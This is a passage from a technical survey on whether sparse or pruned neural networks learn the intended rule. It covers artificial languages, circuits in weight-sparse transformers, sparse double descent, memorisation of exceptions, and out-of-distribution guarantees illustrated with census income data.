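Sparsity favours the rule that a given kind of network can represent with the fewest parameters, which may not be the rule that produced the data. Torres and Futrell (2023) measured this preference directly in *Simpler neural networks prefer subregular languages*. They trained small LSTMs with five memory units, using the random gates of Louizos and colleagues as an L0 penalty.

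The tasks were artificial languages over the letters a, b and c, in matched sets of three. In one set, the first language forbids "ac" as neighbouring letters, the second forbids a c anywhere after an a, and the third forbids a c after an odd number of a's. The word "aac" breaks the first two rules and obeys the third. Linguists call the first two languages subregular. They are simple examples of a class that may include all the sound patterns of human languages. The third falls outside that class because it requires tracking whether the number of a's is odd or even. By one standard measure, the size of the smallest finite-state machine that recognises each language, all three are equally complex.

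The languages in each set are not equally complex for an LSTM. Torres and Futrell trained networks at many penalty strengths and compared the sizes of those that came within 0.01 bits per letter of the true probabilities. The table shows how many extra nonzero parameters the third language in each set needed. That language requires keeping track of odd and even in the "ac" and "ab and ba" sets, and counting a's in threes in the "aac" set.

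| Set | Compared with the neighbouring-letters language | Compared with the letter-order language |
|---|---|---|
| ac | 1.0 (not significant) | 5.7 |
| aac | 44.7 | 43.7 |
| ab and ba | 23.8 | 22.9 |

They then trained LSTMs on about 1,600 words, all of which obeyed both a subregular rule and an odd-even rule, and tested the networks separately on the language defined by each rule. Networks of every size were closer to the subregular language. The preference was clearest in sparse networks, which modelled the subregular language best when they had about 25 to 75 nonzero parameters. With fewer, they gave every letter the same probability.

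The training data in this experiment fit both rules, so neither is more correct. If the words had come from the odd-even source, the penalty would have pushed the networks further towards the wrong answer. Torres and Futrell see the preference as a possible model of human learning, because people also learn subregular patterns more easily. For the question of whether sparse networks learn rules or memorise cases, the result is more a reason for caution, because two rules with equally short descriptions on one kind of machine can have very different parameter counts in a network.

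The rule that weight decay favours can depend on a network's depth. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, or had unequal numbers and improper nesting. A network could therefore learn to count brackets or to check their nesting, and only strings with equal numbers but improper nesting, such as ")(", would show which. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same two kinds as the training strings. Weight decay made them more likely to follow a consistent rule, but it favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two.

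### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The networks described so far were each trained on one small task. Gao and colleagues looked for rules inside language models trained to predict Python code in general, in which as few as one in 1,000 weights were nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

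For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the job, which they call a circuit. An algorithm learned which internal nodes it could freeze at their average value over the training data while keeping the task loss below a target. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss on code.

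The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, so the circuit was sufficient. Freezing only the circuit, a tiny share of the nodes, made performance much worse, so the circuit was also necessary.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it implements the rule that a programmer would write. An early layer produces two signals, one positive for either kind of opening mark and the other positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a part of the model that copies information between positions, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

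Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and the model used a shortcut. Its circuit, which has only 7 nodes and 4 connections, detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a cut-off. But the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. After 10 symbols, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit is right both times. After 14 symbols, two opening brackets give only 0.143, so the circuit wrongly predicts one closing bracket for a nested list.

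Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model, which got long nested lists wrong. They could also make the model fail by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so sparsity neither caused nor prevented it, but sparsity did make it easy to find. The shortcut resembles the leaky counter, since it works at lengths common in training and fails beyond them.

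These clean circuits come from favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple. They spent about a day interpreting each one by hand. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, was only partly readable. Some nodes also had other functions elsewhere in the model.

Sparsity also made the models worse at predicting code. With the total number of weights fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but higher loss. Enlarging the model while keeping the nonzero count the same made circuits smaller and lowered the loss, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

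A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), used an automated procedure to test whether each weight has its own explanation. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers passed, far more than in a dense comparison model. Readable weights make it easier to check what a model has learned, but as the bracket circuit shows, it may have learned the wrong rule.

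### Parity, and how to tell a bad objective from a failed search

When training misses a known rule, the objective may give a better score to something other than the rule, or the rule may score better and gradient descent may have failed to reach it. To tell which, one can build a network that implements the rule by hand and compare its score on the objective with the trained network's. In the LSTM counting test by Lan and colleagues, the trained networks scored better than the hand-built one under L1, so the problem was the objective, not gradient descent.

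Shaw and colleagues made this comparison for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. The simple rule is to go through the string and flip a bit at every 1. They trained on 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols and tested out-of-distribution performance on strings of 21 to 40 symbols. The network was a transformer with 42 layers, enough for the hand-built version to process one symbol per layer.

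The objective was a description length that gradient descent can minimise, not an L0 or L1 penalty. As in Hinton and van Camp's method, a weight adds few bits if it doesn't need to be precise. Weights also add few bits if they cluster around a small set of shared values, such as zero. All three networks below were right on every training string.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
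|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Training loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the penalty improved the randomly started network by only four points. The problem appears to be the search, because the objective strongly favours the hand-built network in the third row, whose total is about 3,200 times lower than that of the network training found. An experimenter who saw only the first two rows might instead conclude that description length is a poor guide to the rule.

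The trained network's description was also too long to compress the data. Sending the 100,000 labels directly takes at most 100,000 bits, and describing the network took 28 times as many. The network fitted the data perfectly, but by the standard of the two-part code this was no evidence that it had found a pattern.

Replacing Adam, the optimiser used for the table, with ordinary gradient descent didn't help. The labels then took 158,000 bits, and the network reached 49.6% on the longer strings.

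Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller problem, where a network with 16 hidden units had to copy four binary values. A hand-built solution took 99 bits in total. The best trained network also copied every input correctly but took 337 bits. The hand-built network's weights had only a few separate values, so they took few bits to describe. During training, the set of shared values collapsed into a single broad cluster, and Shaw and colleagues suspect that this kept the network from reaching the short solution.

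The network that training found scored far worse than the parity rule, so the objective was not the reason for this failure. But the rule may not have the lowest possible score. Some other network, perhaps one that is right only up to 20 symbols, might have an even shorter description, and a better search would then find that network instead.

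## Do sparser networks predict better on new data from the same source?

Nobody knows the exact rule behind most data, such as photographs or ordinary text, so researchers judge a network by its loss on held-out cases from the same source. Sparser networks have the largest advantage on this test when the data are scarce or some labels are wrong. With plenty of data the advantage shrinks or disappears, and removing parameters can make predictions worse when the data include exceptions worth memorising.

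### A small teacher and a larger student

Barth and von Petersenn first tested the description-length argument on data they knew came from a simple source. They generated the data with a small network, the teacher, and trained a larger network, the student, to predict them. Both networks have two inputs and one output. The teacher has hidden layers of 5 and 8 units and 72 parameters, while the student has two hidden layers of 25 units and 751 parameters. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two networks' layer sizes. The appendix gives them as here, and the dense student and its data together take up about 3,100 bytes, which fits 751 parameters of 4 bytes each.) Each target was the teacher's output plus Gaussian noise, so a student with more parameters than it needed could lower its training loss by fitting the noise.

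Varying λ produced students of many sizes. With 300 training examples, loss on new data was lowest for medium-sized students, because very small ones couldn't match the teacher and large ones fitted the noise. Smaller students generally predicted better with only 30 examples, while larger students did better with 2,000.

The reversal is a little surprising, because the teacher had only 72 parameters. A sparse student that had found the teacher's function would have predicted at least as well as a dense one, however much data they were trained on. The sparse students probably found a cruder approximation, which was good enough to beat an overfitted dense network at 30 examples but not a well-trained one at 2,000.

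Total description lengths are weaker evidence about prediction than they seem, because they include the bytes needed to store the weights. On the noisier data, relaxed L1 cut the total from 3,105 bytes to 180 with 30 examples, and from about 13,270 to 10,580 with 2,000. Nearly all of these savings, about 2,900 and 2,700 bytes, come from not having to store the dense student's weights, which take about 3,000 bytes.

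The student with the lowest test loss was slightly larger than the one with the shortest total description. Barth and von Petersenn don't explain this, but their encoding may penalise weights too heavily. It uses 32 bits for every weight, and a weight fitted to a few hundred noisy examples doesn't need that much precision.

### Wikipedia text

They then trained a transformer with 308 million parameters on three subsets of Wikipedia. The smallest has about one byte of text per parameter and the largest has 20. The table gives the total description length (network plus encoded text) in megabytes.

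| Text | Dense, 308 million parameters | Dense, 25 million | Dense, 4 million | Smooth count | Relaxed L1 | PMMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,270 | 146 | 70 | 61 | 61 | 94 |
| 1,232 | 1,410 | 306 | 254 | 239 | 214 | 299 |
| 6,160 | 2,060 | 1,080 | 1,130 | 973 | 971 | 1,220 |

For 300 MB of text, the penalties shortened the description of the large transformer about twentyfold, from 1,270 MB to 61 MB. But the dense transformer is a weak baseline, because its weights take about 1,230 MB, four times the size of the uncompressed text. A dense network with 4 million parameters needs only 70 MB in total, and the penalties improve on that by 13%. On the larger subsets, relaxed L1 does 16% and 10% better than the better of the two small dense networks, while PMMP always does worse than that network.

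So most of the twentyfold gain comes from using a network of a sensible size, which could also be a small dense one. The remaining 10 to 16% comes from letting training choose which weights to keep. That figure may be too high, since Barth and von Petersenn tried only two small dense sizes, and one in between might have done better.

The loss on new text followed a similar pattern. At 300 MB, both relaxed L1 and the smooth count produced U-shaped curves. At 1.2 GB, relaxed L1 still did, but the smooth count showed no clear U-shape. Sparse networks' advantage over dense networks of the same size was clearest on the largest subset.

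The number of passes over the data probably matters here. The transformer trained on the smallest subset 20 times, the middle one 4 times and the largest once, which kept the number of updates about equal. Memorising a passage doesn't lower the training loss if the passage never appears again, so with a single pass a penalty has little overfitting to prevent. Large language models mostly train on each passage once, so the 300 MB result is a poor guide to them.

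### When moderate pruning makes overfitting worse

He, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Sparse Double Descent* that removing parameters until the test loss stops falling, the procedure a U-shaped curve suggests, can go wrong. They gave 20%, 40% or 80% of the training images wrong labels, trained standard image classifiers, then repeatedly deleted 20% of the remaining weights and retrained.

Light pruning changed little. Further pruning lowered test accuracy while the network still fitted nearly all of its training labels, including the wrong ones. Past a certain sparsity, the network could no longer fit the wrong labels, and test accuracy rose, often well above that of the dense network. This usually required removing more than 90% of the weights. Eventually too few weights were left to do the task. The pattern is named after "double descent", an earlier finding that test error can fall,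 rise and fall again as networks get larger.

Linear regression shows why models of intermediate size can predict worst. Suppose a model is fitted to 100 observations with p independent features and noise of variance 1, using the smallest weights when many settings fit exactly. The noise adds p/(99 − p) to the expected squared error on new data if p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) if p is above 101, so the added error is largest when p is close to 100.

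| Features kept | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

With about 100 features, there is only just enough freedom to fit every observation, and doing so takes extreme weights. With 1,000 features, the model can spread each observation's noise thinly over many weights. With 10, it can't fit much of the noise at all. Cutting the model from 1,000 features to 110 therefore makes it much worse, and anyone who stopped there would conclude that sparsity is harmful. (The table leaves out the error from deleting features that matter, which eventually dominates.)

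He et al. didn't see the effect without wrong labels, though they suggest that ordinary fluctuations in accuracy might hide it. It also mostly vanished when they used each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final one. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise, so stopping early avoids the loss of accuracy that memorising causes.

He and colleagues took the sparse networks that predicted well, restored their deleted weights and continued training. Even with a small learning rate, the networks went back to memorising wrong labels. At these sparsities, the limit on the number of parameters regularised the networks.

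*The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (2023) reports the same pattern in a vision transformer at every rate of label noise tested. In *DSD²* (2023), Quétu and Tartaglione describe a training method that avoids the dip and improves generalisation.

Training for sparsity alone worked much less well than also training for flatness, which means keeping the loss low even after the worst small change to the weights. *SAFE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 images with corrupted labels, using ADMM pruning as the sparsity-only method. The table gives accuracy on clean images in percent.

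| Weights deleted | 25% corrupted, sparsity only | 25% corrupted, sparsity and flatness | 50% corrupted, sparsity only | 50% corrupted, sparsity and flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.0 | 90.6 | 59.2 | 86.5 |
| 80% | 76.2 | 91.3 | 62.7 | 86.6 |
| 90% | 79.4 | 90.7 | 66.6 | 86.5 |
| 95% | 77.7 | 89.9 | 67.1 | 85.2 |

With half the labels corrupted, raising sparsity from 70% to 95% adds 8 points, while flatness adds 18 to 27. Lee and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone is a poor remedy for label noise. They also report double descent in the sparsity-only results at 25% corruption, but the initial drop, from 77.0 to 76.2, is within the variation between runs.

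The flatness result is easier to explain by description length than by parameter counting, because L0 counts every nonzero weight equally, even those that need little precision.

### Exceptions worth storing

A network should ignore training cases that don't fit the rule if their labels are wrong, but not if they are real exceptions. English forms most past tenses by adding "-ed", and a network that knows only this rule will always get "went" wrong. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed a mathematical version of this problem. In their model, most training labels follow a rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. A fraction ε are random and stand for facts. A good network should apply the rule to new inputs and also return the stored label for every fact.

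During training, the facts look the same as wrong labels. If ε is 0.1, 10% of the labels are random. Half of these match the rule by chance, and the other half, 5% of the data, contradict it. Nothing in the data shows whether these contradictions are mistakes to ignore or exceptions to remember, so no penalty can separate the two. The right λ therefore depends on what the network is for.

Farné and colleagues used an L2 penalty throughout. In a linear model, no value of the penalty strength λ does well on both the rule and the facts. A small λ lets the model recall more of the facts, but the λ that is best for the rule makes it forget many of them.

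Adding a very wide layer of random, fixed units in front of the trained weights changes this. The layer's response to an input has a linear part, of strength a, which carries the rule, and a nonlinear part, of strength b. Random inputs with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the nonlinear part hardly connects them. It therefore lets the network adjust its answer for each training case while changing almost nothing elsewhere. On new inputs, the network behaves like a linear model with a penalty of λ + b instead of λ.

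For the squared loss, the rule is learned best when

λ + b = a × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

which is 0.94a for ε = 0.1. ReLU units have a = 0.25 and b = 0.09, so the best λ is about 0.14, and at that strength the network forgets some facts. With other units, for which b is exactly 0.94a, the best λ is zero. Such a network recalls every fact and still predicts new cases as well as any network in this family. If b is larger still, it recalls everything but learns the rule less well.

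Memorising exceptions therefore doesn't have to hurt prediction, but it requires spare parameters. Farné and colleagues found that narrower random layers were worse at doing both, and that only a sufficiently wide layer could recall every fact. They varied width and not the number of nonzero weights, so this is indirect evidence against very sparse networks for such tasks. When some labels are random, their networks also need about four times as much data to halve the error on the rule, while the best possible method would need only twice as much.

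They also tried real images, with correct labels on cats and dogs and random labels on 1,228 photos of cars. They trained a network without any penalty, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer under L2 penalties of different strengths. At the penalty strength with the lowest error on new cats and dogs, a four-layer network still recalled the label of every car. A random, untrained network failed to recall many of them at its best setting. The test may be easier than the theory's version, however, because a network can tell cars from animals and handle them separately, whereas irregular verbs don't look different from regular ones.

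### What pruning removes first

Under an L0 penalty, storing an exception lowers the training objective only if the exception occurs often enough to offset the penalty on the extra weights. Suppose it takes four weights, as in a ReLU network that gives the exception its own unit, and each weight adds 17 bits to the description, as in the earlier example with 20 nonzero weights, for a total of 68 bits. If the network would otherwise give the right answer a probability of 1%, storing the exception saves at most 6.6 bits per occurrence, so it must occur at least 11 times in the training data to shorten the total description.

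Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such losses in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of magnitude pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test images had a different most common prediction among the pruned networks than among the unpruned ones.

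| Weights deleted | Accuracy (%) | Classes significantly affected | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

About 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance alone at the significance threshold used, so the result at 30% sparsity means little. The results at higher sparsity are well beyond chance. Deleting half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but the losses were concentrated in a minority of classes and were much larger than the gains in others.

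Reducing precision did less damage than deleting weights. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 makes a network four times smaller, and it affected 119 classes, with an accuracy of 76.46%. Deleting 70% of the weights saves no more space but affected 372 classes. So penalising the number of weights isn't always the least harmful way to shorten a network's description.

The images with changed predictions were already hard for the unpruned networks, which got only about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people look at a sample of 1,230 images without telling them which ones had changed predictions. These people judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also found that 44% of the affected images required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared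 with 9% of the others.

So pruning makes a network forget some wrong labels, which is no loss, but also some useful distinctions, such as the difference between two kinds of crab. Hooker and colleagues describe the damage as falling on the "long tail" of infrequent cases. Their human study only partly supports this, because it measured how difficult and how well labelled the images were, not how rare they were.

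Language models show a similar split. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), almost every model's question-answering score collapsed once pruning removed more than 40 to 50% of the weights, while its ability to predict text declined more gradually. The paper interprets this as factual recall disappearing more abruptly than fluent language. That fits the account above, since a particular fact may appear only a few times in the training text, while grammar appears in every sentence.

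Newer models also seem to have fewer unneeded weights. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* reports that efficient recent models such as LLaMA-3.2-3B lose performance sooner than older, larger ones when pruned. In Lee and colleagues' tests, deleting half the weights with the best of their methods raised loss on Wikipedia text by 0.26 bits per token for LLaMA-2 7B and by 0.47 for the newer LLaMA-3 8B.

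## Do sparser models hold up when the data change?

All the tests in the previous section used new cases from the same source as the training data. But a hospital may use a model trained on another hospital's patients, and classical learning theory doesn't cover that situation. Two rules can agree on nearly every case from one source and disagree on nearly every case from another.

### An input that never varies

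Aaronson and colleagues reduce the problem to two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The true label is x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every training case. The rule x₁ XOR x₂, which gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, therefore also fits the training data perfectly. But if x₂ is 1 in every test case, this rule gets every label wrong. More data from the training source can't distinguish it from the true rule, because x₂ is always 0 there.

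The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1946. He defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards, so every green emerald found before that date is also grue. Aaronson and colleagues answer that "emeralds are green" depends on one feature, the kind of stone, while "emeralds are grue" also depends on the date. Goodman's reply to this kind of answer was that in a language with "grue" as a basic word, "green" needs a date in its definition. Sparsity therefore favours the ordinary rule only once the features are fixed, and Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world is already divided into features.

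Given the features, they can prove a guarantee. Suppose that the true rule depends on at most k of n features, and consider only candidate rules that also depend on at most k. Let d be the VC-dimension of the rules that k given features allow. The theorem needs about

(d + k log n) / ε

training examples, leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor. With high probability, every candidate that fits all of them has an error of at most ε on the training source. It also has an error of at most ε on any other source where the features that it or the true rule uses have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change in any way.

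The proof has three steps:

1. There are at most n^k ways to choose the k features. Allowing all of them raises the VC-dimension from d to at most 4d + 10k ln n.
2. The classical theorem for a single source then applies. A candidate that fits enough training examples disagrees with the true rule on at most a fraction ε of cases from that source.
3. Whether the two rules disagree on a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, which are at most 2k features. If these have the same joint distribution in the test source, disagreements are exactly as common there.

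The Occam bound makes the first two steps easy for yes-or-no features. There are 16 possible rules on any two such features, so 1,000 features give about 8 million candidate two-feature rules. Getting an error below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 1,900 examples, or about 3,300 with a million features.

In the XOR example, the theorem covers the rule x₁ because the distribution of x₁ stays the same. It gives no guarantee for the rule x₁ XOR x₂, because the distribution of x₂ changes. A learner limited to one feature can't choose the XOR rule, but a learner allowed two can choose either, so it needs something else, such as a penalty on features, to make it choose x₁.

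The training and test distributions needn't match exactly. Suppose that any event involving the relevant features that has a probability of at least ε in the test source is at least a quarter as likely in the training source. Then four times as many examples are enough. But if a combination of those features' values is common in the test source and never occurs in training, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many training examples there are.

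Another version applies when no sparse rule fits the data perfectly. If the best training error is 5% and a single rule has 5% error in training and 7% in the test source, the learned rule's test error is at most 5% + 5% + 7% = 17%, plus ε. This bound again assumes matching distributions.

Subspace juntas, the rules that depend on k weighted sums of the inputs, have a similar guarantee. It requires the sums that either rule uses to have the same joint distribution in both sources. Ignoring constants, finding k sums of n inputs adds k × n to the bound. That is 5,000 for 5 sums of 1,000 inputs, while choosing 5 of the inputs adds only about 35. The requirement on the distribution is also harder to meet, because a sum that gives weight to all 1,000 inputs can shift when any one of them does. The rules must also have a finite VC-dimension, which excludes the square-wave classifier.

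### Few weights or few inputs

The theorem is about feature sparsity, whereas an L0 or L1 penalty on a network acts on its parameters. In a linear model with one weight per feature, feature sparsity and parameter sparsity are the same. In a neural network, an input can affect the output only if it has at least one nonzero weight, so a network with 50 nonzero weights depends on at most 50 inputs.

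This limit is useless for most pruned networks. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 inputs, and a classifier with 1.65 million weights still has 82,500 after losing 95% of them, enough to use every input many times. The limit is even less useful for convolutional networks, because each filter slides across the whole image. Deleting one of a filter's weights changes what it computes everywhere, but usually doesn't stop the network from using any particular pixel, such as the red one in the corner of the cat and dog photos.

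A penalty on parameters reduces the number of inputs a network uses if the penalty groups all the weights leaving each input. Louizos and colleagues used gates to remove 518 of a digit classifier's 784 inputs this way. But a rule that depends on only two inputs may need thousands of weights if it is complicated enough.

### Income in California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tested their idea on 2024 US census data. They trained and validated a model on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then used 58,797 Texans as the out-of-distribution test. They turned each category, such as an occupation, into its own yes-or-no column, which gave 711 columns. Of these, 287 came from the questions normally used for this task, and the rest were included as possible distractions. The model was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty and one weight per column.

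The table shows results for 8 of their 17 penalty strengths, averaged over five random splits of the Californian data. Here λ is the penalty relative to the loss summed over all examples. Accuracy is balanced, meaning it averages the accuracies on people earning above and below $50,000.

| λ | Nonzero weights | California, validation (%) | Texas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
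| 644 | 52 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| 188 | 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 67 | 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 10 | 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 2 | 672 | 87.7 | 82.9 |
| 0.2 | 701 | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| 0.01 | 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 features, then fell by 9.5 points as more features were added. Validation accuracy in California hardly changed over the same range, so someone using it to choose λ would not have seen the drop coming. Choosing the sparsest model within one standard deviation of the best validation accuracy would have helped, because that rule selects the model with 102 features.

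Aaronson and colleagues link the fall to features that are distributed differently in the two states. They measured the gap between each feature's distributions in California and Texas. The largest gap among the features in use began to rise at about 100 features, close to where accuracy in Texas peaked. They are cautious about this link because their theorem concerns the joint distribution of the features, and they compared one feature at a time. They also don't know which features the true rule uses.

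The number of features probably isn't the main reason for the fall. Accuracy in Texas fell by only 1.4 points when the model went from 102 features to 604, but by 8.1 points when it went from 604 to 702. Between the last two rows, the model gained about one feature on average and lost 1.7 points, while the penalty became 20 times weaker. A weaker L1 penalty also lets the weights grow, so much of the fall may come from large weights on columns that mean something different in Texas. Refitting the 102-feature model without a penalty, as the relaxed lasso does, would help separate the effect of larger weights from that of more features, but Aaronson and colleagues didn't try it.

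The data preparation may also have contributed. Columns for categories that occur only in California are zero for every Texan, so what the model learned from them cannot help it in Texas.

### Shrinking towards something other than zero

A penalty on the weights keeps a feature's effect near zero unless the data support a larger one. This reduces overfitting, but it doesn't help to decide which effects found in California will also hold in Texas, and neither does more data from California. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) got that information from language models. They repeatedly asked the models for a plausible set of coefficients, averaged the answers, and used an L2 penalty to pull the regression towards that average instead of towards zero.

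In the earlier one-coefficient example, an L2 penalty with λ = 1 shrank an unpenalised estimate of 3 to 1. If the same penalty shrinks the estimate toward 2.5 instead of zero, the result is 2.67.

The method's new target improved out-of-distribution prediction on four of five tabular datasets, which were split by things like the age of the housing or the group of patients recruited. It lowered the squared error by up to 7.9%. Shuffling the coefficients among the features or flipping their signs at random removed the gain, so it came from knowledge about particular features.

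But on three datasets, prediction improved just as much on data from the training source, which suggests that the new target was simply a better regulariser. It improved transfer specifically on only one dataset, which had enough training data that the gain on data from the training source vanished. The choice of language model also affected the results more than the new target did on average. Cross-validation could rule out the worst targets but couldn't reliably find the best.

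These experiments used an L2 penalty, so they don't test sparsity. Langseth and colleagues mention a related method, LLM-Lasso, in which a language model scores how strongly the lasso should penalise each feature. A feature that is likely to be irrelevant in other settings could then get a larger penalty.

### Pruned image classifiers on damaged photos

A common out-of-distribution test for image networks uses photos with noise, blur, simulated bad weather or digital damage. The theorem on sparse rules doesn't help here, because these changes can alter every pixel in a photo.

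In early work, Hooker and colleagues found that gradual magnitude pruning of an ImageNet classifier cut accuracy on damaged images by as much as 40%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed high. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, suspected that the pruning method was the cause. They compared six methods on five networks, deleting between 50% and 95% of the weights and running each combination five times. They trained the networks on clean CIFAR-10 photos and tested them on the same kind of photos with 15 types of damage.

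| Type of method | What it does | Accuracy on damaged photos, compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Deletes small weights during or after training, then continues training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Rewinding | Trains, deletes small weights, returns the weights or the learning rate to an early stage, and repeats | Moderately higher |
| Selection at the start | Keeps the random starting weights and only learns which ones to delete | Higher still, though accuracy on clean photos is sometimes slightly lower |

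The last two types build on Frankle and Carbin's "lottery ticket" idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task alone. Selection at the start worked best in large networks, which have more random weights to choose from.

At a given sparsity, all six methods leave the same number of nonzero weights, but some made the networks more robust and others made them less robust. The L0 norm therefore can't explain the difference. Diffenderfer and colleagues say they don't know why only some methods helped. It also isn't clear that the robust networks followed a simpler rule.

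Later results are mixed. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) trained sparse versions of several image networks that matched the dense networks' accuracy on clean photos but, in several settings, did worse on damaged ones. Kim also cites a 2022 study in which lottery tickets matched or beat dense networks on changed data at suitable sparsity levels, though some kinds of change hurt them more.

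Kim then tested replacing a dense network with a sparse one in a system that sends uncertain cases to a person. Kim set the threshold so that the dense network's least confident 10% of cases went to review, and kept it the same after the swap. Between 7% and 10% of all decisions to accept or review changed. If the sparse network also sends 10% of cases to review, it lets through between a third and a half of the cases that the dense network would have flagged. These were ordinary test photos, so networks with equal accuracy can behave differently even when the data stay the same. Kim doesn't attribute all of this to sparsity, and two dense networks might well differ too.

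### Pruning what differs between sources

If the training data come from several sources, researchers can look for rules that work in all of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains the best-known method, invariant risk minimisation, which trains a network's internal features so that the same classifier on top of them is best for every source. The method assumes that spurious correlations, meaning patterns that predict the label only in some sources, vary across the training sources while the real relationship stays the same.

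*SFP* (2023) describes a pruning method that looks for spurious features during training and removes the parts of the network that depend strongly on them. *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* (2023) cites studies in which pruning substantially improved out-of-distribution results, but argues that common ways of training sparse networks are flawed for this purpose.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) computes the slope of the loss for each weight separately on each source, such as photos, sketches or paintings, and scores the weight by whether the slopes have the same sign. If they do, training on any of the sources would move the weight in the same direction, and the method protects it from deletion. If the signs conflict, the weight probably serves something specific to one source, and the method is more likely to delete it. Each weight has a random gate,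 similar to those of Louizos and colleagues.

Networks with 40% of their weights deleted beat dense networks on five image datasets when tested on a source left out of training. With 80% deleted, they were usually slightly worse, but kept over 98% of the dense networks' accuracy. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, did much worse at that level. Sazdar and colleagues point out that a weight may be large because it responds to a peculiarity of one source.

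The method can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut fails somewhere in the training data. If the top-left pixel is red in every photo, sketch and painting, the slopes agree, and the method has no basis for deleting the weights that use that pixel.

Experiments on language models also suggest that which weights are trained matters more than how many. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) studied LoRA, which adapts a trained model by adding small trainable matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train only 10,000 of the roughly 20 million added numbers. When they picked the 10,000 at random, the model scored 9.8% on school maths problems, about the same as its 9.5% before training. When they picked the ones with the most consistent slopes, it scored 64.2%, compared with 62.8% when they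 trained all 20 million.

On maths problems of a different kind from the training problems, updating a well-chosen subset of under 1% of the model worked as well as updating all of it, or better. But the model itself stayed dense, because only the changes to it were sparse.

Sparsity and robustness may also have a common cause. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that a large learning rate produces both. So if a network is both robust and easy to prune, pruning isn't necessarily what made it robust.

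### When the misleading feature is the simpler one

In the XOR example, the wrong rule used one more feature than the right one, but often the wrong rule uses fewer. Suppose the true label is x₁ XOR x₃, but x₂ equals the label in every training case. The rule x₂ then fits perfectly with a single feature, so any penalty on the number of features favours it over the true rule, which needs two. The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues doesn't rule this out, and its guarantee no longer applies once x₂ stops matching the label.

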